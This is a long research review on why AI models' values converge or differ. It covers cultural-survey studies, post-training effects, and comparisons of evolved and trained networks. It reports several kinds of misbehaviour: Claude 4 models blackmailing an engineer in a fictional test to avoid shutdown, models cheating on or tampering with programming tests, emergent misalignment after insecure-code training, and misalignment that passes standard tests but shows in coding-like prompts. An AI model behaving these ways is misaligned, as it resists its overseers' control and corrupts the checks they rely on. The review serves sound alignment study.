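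Unrelated requests are a weak baseline for measuring convergence, because any two advertisements for a phone case will have a lot in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, the threshold that was supposed to indicate convergence. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some unusual similarity remains. Nobody has yet collected human answers to the same requests for comparison.

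The best-known example in the original study was the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Schaeffer and colleagues gave it to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80% of the answers compared time to a river. The figure was 90% for answers from 43 of the original models, none of which were among the 15. The models clearly agree, but they may have picked up the comparison from human writing, where it is very common. Sharing a metaphor also doesn't imply sharing values, since two people could both call time a river and have very different values.

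### Whose values the answers resemble

Surveys measure values more directly and allow comparison with real people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One is about moral concerns such as loyalty, purity and care. The other, from the World Values Survey, is about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They repeated each questionnaire 20 times per model and compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

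On both surveys, all the models answered more like Americans than Chinese people, even though the Chinese government requires models made in China to embody socialist values. On the second survey, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese made little difference. On the first survey, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so the measure may be slightly biased towards Americans. But the models' answers leaned considerably further towards Americans than those average answers did.

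Other studies mostly agree. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that American culture dominated the default answers of eight models, and that none of the models gave answers close to Chinese culture, although two were made in China. But *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that two Chinese models broadly reflected Chinese values when prompted in Chinese. Qwen matched those values closely, while DeepSeek was more indulgent than any other model in the study. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt, in a direction that varies by topic.

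*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) placed models on a map of world cultures, with one axis running from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models ten questions each, in 30 wordings. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten all fell in the self-expressive half of the map, where Western countries tend to be.

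Within that half, the models were far from identical. GPT-4o and the Chinese model Yi-6B were about 0.5 units apart, while GPT-4o and its smaller sibling GPT-4o-mini were about 3 units apart. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. To check how much such positions mean, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

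The ratio was above 1 in 42% of measurable cases. A high ratio means that giving the survey once doesn't reliably distinguish a model from the others, either because the answers are very noisy or because the models agree so closely that there is little difference to detect.

Khan and colleagues found similar problems with 180 opinion questions. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for words instead of a number, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When they prompted models to answer like people from particular countries, the models' answers were on average two to six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Some of this gap may arise because national figures average out individual quirks, so a single person might also look far from every country.

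The broad lean towards Western answers has appeared across different models and questionnaires, so I would trust it more than any model's exact position. The surveys measure only what models say, but they place models' stated values within the human range, though closer to some people's values than to others'. The distance between models' stated values and people's is very small compared with the differences among evolved minds.

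### Tight training or shared text

Models could agree because gradient descent produces much the same values whatever the training data, or because models closely reflect their data and developers use much of the same data. These explanations are hard to separate using existing models, because even Chinese and American ones may have a lot of training text in common. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers in different regions may share data, or that some models may have been trained on other models' output.

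In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argues that data matters more than gradient descent or the network's design. He would not expect GPT-3 to behave very differently from an older kind of network that predicted text equally well. If he is right, training a model on different text should change its values.

Models trained only on old text are a first step towards testing how training text affects a model's values. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, with cut-off dates from 1875 to 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish printed before 1918. When the researchers prompted two of them with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller one produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, and the larger one invented population figures. Given a neutral opening,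 the larger one wrote a birth notice. So these models reproduce the prejudices in their data, at least when given a leading prompt. But a modern pretrained model might continue the same phrase similarly, because it can also imitate old newspapers.

Asking models for moral verdicts would be more informative. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) took 12 moral questions that make sense both in 1930 and today, and put them to a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. It recorded whether the model judged each situation good, bad or neither. The experiment was designed to test whether people could predict these verdicts, but the same method could compare many models' values. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that a model of old texts may not be a model of the writers' minds, and that the written record is a biased sample of what people did.

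A proper test would compare pairs of models that share less and less:

| Training data of the two models | What strong agreement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same text, different random starting weights | chance matters little |
| Two random halves of the same collection | the particular documents matter little |
| Polish from before 1918 and modern Chinese | all human writing pushes models the same way, or training does |
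| Human writing and data with no human source | training itself confines values tightly |

If agreement were strong in the first two rows, weaker in the third and absent in the fourth, the similarity of today's models would come almost entirely from their data. The English models with early cut-offs aren't enough for the third row, because a collection of text that ends in 1930 can contain everything in one that ends in 1875. Both models in a pair would also need the same post-training, or none, since modern chat examples would reintroduce modern values.

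The fourth row is the hardest, because a model that had never seen human language couldn't answer a survey. Researchers could simulate a society of simple agents with values unlike ours, such as no interest in fairness, and train a model on their messages. Researchers could then put this model and one trained on human text into the same game and compare what each pursues. The agents could not be language models, since those have already learned from human text.

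Viteri guesses that octopuses able to invent modern AI would have reasonably human values, because they would first have had to build a global economy, which requires cooperation on a huge scale. A model trained on their writing might then resemble one trained on ours. He admits that he has not shown that large-scale cooperation leads to human values, and that one can imagine a well-coordinated civilisation devoted to making paperclips.

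If shared text does explain the agreement, today's models could also share errors. People write more about some parts of their lives than others, and often describe themselves as better than they are. If their writing misrepresents a value, every model trained on that writing could learn the same wrong version of it.

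## How fine-tuning and reward change those values

Post-training makes one of a network's many characters the default. It usually uses far less data than pretraining, and developers choose that data with the model's behaviour in mind.

### Four kinds of signal

Suppose a user shows a model a dull short story and asks whether it is ready for a publisher. Developers who want an honest but kind answer can train for it in several ways.

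One way to change a model's values is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write a reply and the model learns to predict it, as it learned to predict text in pretraining. The training doesn't include an explanation of why the reply was good. From a review of a beginner's work, for example, the model could learn to be honest, to be gentle with beginners, or to open every review with a compliment.

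Developers can also ask people, or another AI system, which of two replies is better. Training methods usually assume that each reply has a reward r, and that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

If raters choose a flattering reply over an honest one 60% of the time, its reward is about 0.4 higher. In the standard method, which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Value Drifts*, training raises the average reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training reached the ideal balance between the two, the result would be

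new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With a β of 0.5, a reply whose reward is 2 points above the rest becomes about 55 times as likely relative to them. If it started at 1%, it rises to about 36%. If it started at one in a million, the model will still almost never give it. Judgements therefore work mainly by selecting among things the model already does, unless developers weaken the penalty or repeat the process. They also provide information only about differences. If both replies are equally honest, choosing between them teaches the model nothing about honesty.

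A third method is to train on a written statement of values, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. An AI judge can compare replies with the statement, or the model can train on documents that discuss it. The statement can include reasons that sample replies often leave out. But it can't cover every case, and a model may learn the statement's contents without adopting its values.

Finally, developers can reward completed tasks, although this works better for programming than for literary criticism. In one common method, GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above average. If two of eight attempts pass, those two become more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight pass, the model learns nothing from them. Developers also can't tell from a pass alone whether the program works or the model tampered with the tests.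 Such tampering is a form of reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as a systemic risk in large models and no longer just isolated bugs.

### What a few thousand examples can do

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances during post-training by asking 550 questions on 11 topics. They fine-tuned a small Llama model separately on two datasets that weren't designed to teach views on immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points.

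Further training on standard comparisons between replies usually changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies tended to express nearly the same values, so the comparisons contained little information about values. When they made comparisons between replies that clearly differed in values, the stances changed by amounts that depended on the training algorithm.

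Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the data more closely. They took survey questions that most American Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and made sets of 2,500 training examples in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same network on these sets produced models that sided with the Democrats from 0% to 99% of the time. The majority position in the training data was generally even more common in the model's answers. The lean also extended, more weakly, to questions not in the training data.

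Some of this change was a learned preference for certain option numbers rather than a change in values. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the training data usually reversed too. Such a preference would be a poor guide to how the models would act on a political question.

Even so, the political leans spread to other models. Liu and colleagues had the trained models answer 5,000 questions from tests of mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models, including two from different model families, picked up some of the political lean, although the data contained no opinion questions. Developers who train their models on other models' output could therefore make the models' values more similar without intending to.

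### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The training examples were all about code, but the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked out afterwards as interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

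Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 5,400 code examples. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

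Training on other narrow subjects has similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after harmful medical training, 35% after financial training and 27% after sports training.

The most popular explanation builds on the idea that a network contains many characters. A malicious or careless programmer is more likely than a conscientious one to write insecure code without a warning. Gradient descent can therefore make such code more likely by making the whole character more likely, including its opinions on unrelated subjects such as Nazis and medicine. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that supports this account. Quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text activated the pattern most strongly.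 When the researchers artificially increased this activity in the original model, it became misaligned.

Another explanation is that any further training weakens the model's earlier safety training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some patterns of activity weaken in misaligned models and that restoring certain ones makes the models behave better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. The two explanations are compatible, because weakening the helpful character would make the model more likely to take on the others.

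The effect is also far from universal. Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained eight models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. They scored each increase as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.001 for one Qwen model to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The Qwen score may be so low because the training method altered fewer parts of that model.

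Ministral also became worse at ordinary tasks, so lost ability may explain some of its score. But training on good answers to the same prompts caused almost no misalignment in any of the models, so most of the misalignment came from the content of the answers.

Repairing a misaligned model can look easier than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to cure a misaligned model, and that further bad advice didn't bring the misalignment back. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

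In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several common remedies for misalignment, including mixing good examples into the bad data and training on good examples afterwards. The resulting models usually passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad data. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on data that was one-fifth insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary prompts, but to 22% of prompts that resembled coding tasks. A model's measured distance from human values can therefore be small because the test questions miss the situations in which it behaves badly.

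### Learning to cheat

Rewards for completed tasks can have broad effects too. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. The training environments came from Anthropic's actual model training. Dubiński and colleagues recount that a model still misbehaved in some contexts after later training on human preferences.

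One remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model may still cheat, but it has less reason to infer that it is a dishonest character. Similarly, someone who bluffs at poker doesn't usually become a liar at home. The same action can teach different values depending on what it seems to mean. Dubiński and colleagues found that this remedy also left some hidden misbehaviour in their smaller experiments. There was less of it when the model trained on answers it had written itself.

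### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Broad effects can be helpful too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. They thought that earlier safety training, mostly ordinary chat, had not taught the models how to act when they had tools and a goal, so the models relied on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

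The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and tested whether it could be tempted to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with the right action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with careful reasoning about values | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same | about 1% |
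| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action helped only a little, but examples that also explained the action helped much more. The advice in the last row was the most efficient, although it was Claude's advice to a user who faced the dilemma. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote it to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

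In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution mixed with stories of AIs behaving well also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a test on a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later training by reward.

Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not carry over as well, improving the test scores but not the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, a sign that they had not fully taken on the intended character. The researchers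 do not expect these methods to prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Researchers judge good and bad training by different standards, which may help explain why bad training seems to spread more easily. They call a model broadly misaligned if it gives harmful answers to 6% of unrelated questions, but may reasonably say that good training has failed to generalise even when it works in 94% of new situations.

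### How much changes from run to run

Liu and colleagues measured the spread most clearly, by repeating their training with three random seeds for each of three models and five sequences of training methods. The seed changes the order of the examples, some starting weights and, in GRPO, which answers the model tries. The typical standard deviation in how often a model sided with the Democrats was between 0.012 and 0.076, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a median of 0.033.

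If the 11 data mixtures had moved this score evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between mixtures would have been 0.1. A standard deviation of 0.033 between seeds would add 0.001, about 1% of the total. Even the largest standard deviation between seeds would account for less than 6%. The exact share depends on how widely the researchers varied the data, but here chance clearly mattered much less than the choice of examples.

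Chance can matter more when a model is close to a tipping point. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned in one training run but not in the other. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five random seeds and found that fine-tuning made models more harmful every time, though the size of the increase was less predictable. In the most variable case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

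Details of the training schedule may matter little. Zhang and colleagues varied how the step size rose and fell while a model trained on risky financial advice. No schedule they tried clearly improved the model's behaviour without raising its error on the training data.

Pretraining also limits what fine-tuning data can do. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They took two pretrained models and fine-tuned each on both models' instruction data, with three seeds for each combination. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. Cognitive biases aren't values, though, and nobody designed the instruction data to change them, whereas Liu and colleagues designed theirs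 to shift opinions. Fine-tuning seems to strongly affect a trait mainly when the examples are relevant to it.

The same starting network and algorithm can therefore produce a model that sides with Republicans or with Democrats, or one that would end a friendship or reach for a gun. Gradient descent alone constrains values only loosely. Once developers have fixed the starting network, data and objective, repeated runs usually produce models with similar values, at least on these tests. If different companies trained their models toward similar goals, those values would vary even less, and a shared mistake in the goals would shift all of their models in the same direction.

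These experiments repeated only the fine-tuning, so new pretraining runs could produce more variety. Models with similar scores can also differ in how firmly they hold a preference. Liu and colleagues took models that favoured Democratic answers and told them to switch to Republican ones. Models that had been neutral after the first stage of training switched 39% of the time, while those that had favoured the Democrats from the start switched only 14%.

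### Selective breeding

Selective breeding is in some ways a better comparison for post-training than natural selection. In wolves, natural selection favoured whatever traits led to more offspring. Dog breeders chose which animals would have puppies, and could favour herding, guarding or friendliness. Developers similarly choose what to reward. Breeders and developers also choose the situations in which they judge the result.

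Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues began breeding farm foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. After several decades, most foxes in this line sought human company. The team also bred a line for aggression towards people, and those foxes attacked when someone approached the cage. As in the fine-tuning experiments, people used the same method to produce opposite dispositions by choosing different targets.

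Breeding can also have effects that nobody selected for. Foxes bred for tameness more often had floppy ears and white patches, although farm foxes already had some of these traits. Breeders can select for the wrong thing. If they breed from the hens that lay the most eggs in a crowded cage, they may be choosing birds that bully the others away from the food. The egg count doesn't reveal the bullying, just as a program's test results may not reveal that a model cheated.

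The comparison is weaker when it comes to speed and precision. Breeders predict their progress with a simple equation:

R = h²S

R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, h² is the trait's heritability, and S is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population's. Suppose dogs average 5 out of 10 for friendliness and a breeder mates only a group that averages 7. With a heritability of 0.24, the average Miller cited for animal behaviour, the puppies will average about 5.5. Breeders must then wait for those puppies to grow up, whereas gradient descent can take thousands of steps in a day.

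A breeder also cannot pass on what a dog learned during its life, while developers can copy a trained network exactly. Breeders cannot produce a dog that follows a written constitution, because dogs lack the concepts that a model learns in pretraining. But the pretraining data may also describe the tests a model will face, so Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

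Breeding leaves most of a wolf's basic motives in place because the animals still have to eat, avoid danger and raise young. A model doesn't have to do these things, so post-training could in principle remove almost any motive it learned from human text, as long as it could still do well on its training tasks.

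## Experiments that change the process and keep the task

A wolf and a chatbot differ in more than the process that produced them. Unlike a chatbot, a wolf has a body, grows up among other wolves and doesn't learn from text. To isolate the effect of the process, researchers have to keep the task and the starting point fixed and change only the method that adjusts the network. A few have tried this with small networks that draw pictures and with language models.

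### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

In the simplest case, changing the method makes almost no difference on average. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a single network that changes by random mutation:

1. Add a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. If the error does not rise, keep the new weights.
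3. If the error rises by ΔU, keep them with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old ones.
4. Repeat.

The number β sets how strict the selection is. Whitelam and colleagues proved that when mutations are very small,

average change in a weight = −(βσ²/2) × slope of the error

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, although the procedure never calculates a slope.

Suppose a network has one weight, the slope is 2, β is 1, and each mutation is either +0.1 or −0.1. A mutation of −0.1 lowers the error and always survives. A mutation of +0.1 raises it by about 0.2 and survives 82% of the time. The average move is therefore −0.0091, close to the formula's prediction of −0.01. With mutations of ±0.01, the two figures agree to within 1%. On a steeper slope, more of the uphill mutations fail, so the weight moves further on average.

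Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training a network with 90 weights and another with 7,489 to reproduce a sine wave. The mutated weights closely followed those from gradient descent when averaged over 1,000 runs of the small network and 100 of the large one. The researchers' prediction could have been wrong, unlike Frank's common equation, which fits any process of change.

Single runs scattered around the average, and when selection was less strict, some looked nothing like the gradient descent run. The noise could lead separate runs to different solutions, so the proof describes the typical step better than the spread of outcomes. It also covers only one network with a fixed design. It does not apply to large mutations, to populations whose members exchange weights, or to networks that gain new units as they evolve. If evolved and trained networks turn out very different, one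 of these differences is a likely reason.

### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues found such a difference in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They used networks from Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own small network, and picked one or more. The site then mutated the chosen networks, sometimes after combining them, to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue breeding from it.

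Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. The networks started small and occasionally gained a unit or a connection as they evolved.

Kumar and colleagues chose published pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote the evolved network that drew each one in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. For each picture, they then trained a network with the same layered architecture, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to draw the same picture. The trained networks' pictures look the same as the originals.

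The networks are simple enough to inspect completely. Each hidden unit, like the output, has a value for every pixel, so the researchers could display it as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some units show the outline of the skull, and others show the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the units show an irregular patchwork, much of it unlike a skull, and the two sides match only in the final output.

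The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture.

| Picture | Varying a weight in the evolved network | Varying a weight in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | can open the mouth or make one eye wink | distorts the face |
| Butterfly | changes both wings together | often makes the wings mismatched |
| Apple | can swing the stem and leave the rest alone | changes the stem along with the apple's size |

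Kumar and colleagues call the evolved kind of organisation a "unified factored representation". It is unified because the network stores each regularity, such as symmetry, once and reuses it. It is factored because separate features have separate controls. They call the other kind a "fractured entangled representation", in which the network handles the same regularity several times and unrelated features interfere with one another. The first kind is like a spreadsheet that keeps the tax rate in one cell, and the second is like one with the rate typed into hundreds of formulas. Both spreadsheets give the right totals at first, but if the rate changes, someone has to correct every formula in the second.

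The trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one if its features lie in combinations of units, so Kumar and colleagues recombined the units using a standard statistical method. This made the patterns slightly tidier, but they were still far messier than the evolved ones. They also varied random combinations of weights and found the same contrast as before. Networks with a more conventional type of unit were disorderly too.

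### Was it evolution?

The comparison changed several things besides the method. People chose which networks would reproduce, and people tend to like symmetry. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so every later mutation built on that symmetry. Gradient descent had no earlier symmetrical stage to build on, because its target was a skull from the first step.

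Picbreeder's visitors also had no fixed target, so someone whose egg turned into a teapot could decide to breed teapots. The evolved networks grew, while the trained ones had their full size from the start. The choice of pictures may also have favoured evolution, since evolved networks had already produced all three.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks towards particular Picbreeder pictures without human selection. These networks had significantly more units and connections than the original networks. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that evolution towards one fixed target can produce the same disorder, although a network's size is only indirect evidence of how well organised it is.

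Three later experiments changed other parts of the comparison.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomised its weights and trained it by gradient descent. The hidden units became partly organised, and many were symmetrical. They then measured organisation in densely wired networks by changing one weight at a time and asking an AI judge whether the network's picture still showed the same object. After they trained the networks and repeatedly removed near-duplicate units, 18% to 28% of the remaining weights passed this test in the best cases. None passed when they used standard methods to cut the networks to the same size. The number of layers also mattered, so part of the contrast comes from the networks' design.

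In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent but trained a second network to compress the activity of the first, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress. The resulting network drew nearly the same butterfly as an ordinary one, but its hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely. Gradient descent can therefore produce orderly networks if training favours order.

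In the third experiment, described in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) had AI models that can interpret images, rather than people, choose the pictures on a rebuilt Picbreeder. The models produced a less varied and less striking collection than people had. One series of pictures chosen by people went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the AI models reached a similar car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Who does the choosing clearly affects what evolves, though Earle and colleagues did not set out to test whether the networks were as orderly inside as those people had bred.

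Natural selection resembles Picbreeder in having no final target and in building on earlier designs. Kumar and colleagues compare the symmetry that appeared early in the Picbreeder skull's ancestry with the two-sided body plan that flatworms evolved and later animals kept. But Picbreeder, unlike natural selection, relied on people choosing images by their appearance. Its results therefore give some reason to expect order from a long history without a fixed goal, and much less reason to expect it from mutation and selection alone.

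### When the hidden difference shows

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested what happens when two networks that draw the same skull have to learn something new. They trained each network to change one region of the picture, such as opening the mouth step by step and then closing it again. After 30 rounds, they checked the rest of the face, which the network had not practised.

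The evolved skull was still intact, while the trained one had gradually decayed, with colour smeared across the face. The evolved networks also kept more of the original picture in three similar tests, on a second change to the butterfly, its change into a fly, and the apple's stem. Gradient descent did the further training in every case, so the difference came from what the networks were like beforehand.

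Those target pictures came from varying a single weight in the evolved network, which could have made the tests too easy for it. But Lehman and Stanley found that this weight was not among those that changed most in the skull test. They also had an image-editing model draw one skull with a smaller nose and another with a differently opened mouth. The evolved network forgot less on these too, though not every edited target they tried worked as well. Adding spare units to the evolved networks increased forgetting.

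The advantage disappeared when the new task did not fit the network's organisation. After learning to paint an X on one side of the skull, all the networks lost much of the original picture. In a separate test with simple graphs, networks built by hand around a symmetrical V-shape forgot more than ordinary networks when they then learned a sawtooth.

Sheppard and colleagues found that networks learned to solve unseen problems sooner when their training also favoured orderly activity. They trained small language-model-style networks on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Such networks often memorise their training problems and only much later learn to solve new ones. An ordinary network typically needed about 79,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems, while a network trained to favour orderly activity as well needed about a twelfth as many.

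Something similar could happen with values. Suppose one model has a single representation of honesty that it uses everywhere, and another has separate habits of honesty for medicine, money and friendship. Both might give identical answers on a test. If developers trained both to be more frank about medical risks, the first might become franker about everything, while the second might change only its medical answers, or might also change its financial answers in some unrelated way. A unified value would not necessarily be safer, because bad training on one subject could also spread more easily to others.

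Large language models probably have some of both kinds of organisation. Kumar and colleagues describe how GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, perhaps because it had learned one method of adding, or perhaps because it had learned more special cases. But training a model to write insecure code can change its answers about Nazis and medicine, which suggests that those subjects have something in common inside the network. Neither example compares an evolved language model with a trained one.

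### Language models that learn by random trials

Nobody has evolved a large language model from scratch, but researchers have used an evolutionary method for post-training. Evolution strategies are algorithms that improve a network by testing random changes to its weights and moving towards those that score best. The version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* works like this:

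1. Make 30 copies of the model and add small random numbers to every weight in each copy.
2. Give all the copies the same tasks and score them.
3. Subtract the average score, so that good copies have positive scores and bad ones negative scores, and rescale the results.
4. For each weight, multiply the random number each copy received by that copy's score, and average the results.
5. Move the original model's weight by a small multiple of that average, then start again.

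Suppose there are only two copies. One had a weight raised by 0.3 and scored +1, while the other had the same weight lowered by 0.1 and scored −1. Multiplying each change by its score and averaging gives (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so the weight goes up. Both results support raising it, since the first copy did well with a higher weight and the second did badly with a lower one.

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods. The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They used seven Qwen and Llama models with between half a billion and eight billion weights, and gave every method the same number of trials. Evolution strategies improved accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO.

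A second task had a badly designed reward. The researchers rewarded a Qwen model for giving answers as short as the shortest correct one, such as "Red" when asked to name a primary colour, but did not check whether the answers were right. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to give short strings of meaningless symbols. It stopped when the researchers used a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. With evolution strategies, the model never did this, even without a penalty.

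Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies raise the average score of many slightly altered copies of a model. A trick that works only with very precise weights would fail in most of the copies. They have no direct evidence for this, and a trick that tolerates small changes to the weights could still succeed. If natural selection works similarly, it would favour values that survive small mutations, whether good or bad.

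The reward also varied less between runs with evolution strategies than with GRPO. Over four runs at each setting, its standard deviation was 0.004 to 0.008 for evolution strategies and 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO, even after the researchers left out the models that had exploited the reward. This shows less variation in the behaviour the reward measured, on one task with one model.

### What later comparisons found

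Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the Countdown comparison on two of the same models and added three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by no more than about four points. The Countdown results are very different from the earlier ones:

| Model | Comparison by | Evolution strategies | GRPO (best result) |
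|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies did about equally well in both studies, but GRPO did much better in the second. Some of the advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported for evolution strategies may therefore reflect how well they ran GRPO. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the GRPO results may differ because of software, settings or evaluation.

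They also tested whether the Qwen model kept its old abilities while it learned Countdown. Under evolution strategies, its score on a test of everyday common sense fell by about 10% from its best level, and kept falling after Countdown performance stopped improving at around 200 steps. Under GRPO, the score hardly changed. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. Evolution strategies changed most of the weights, while GRPO left about 95% of them almost unchanged.

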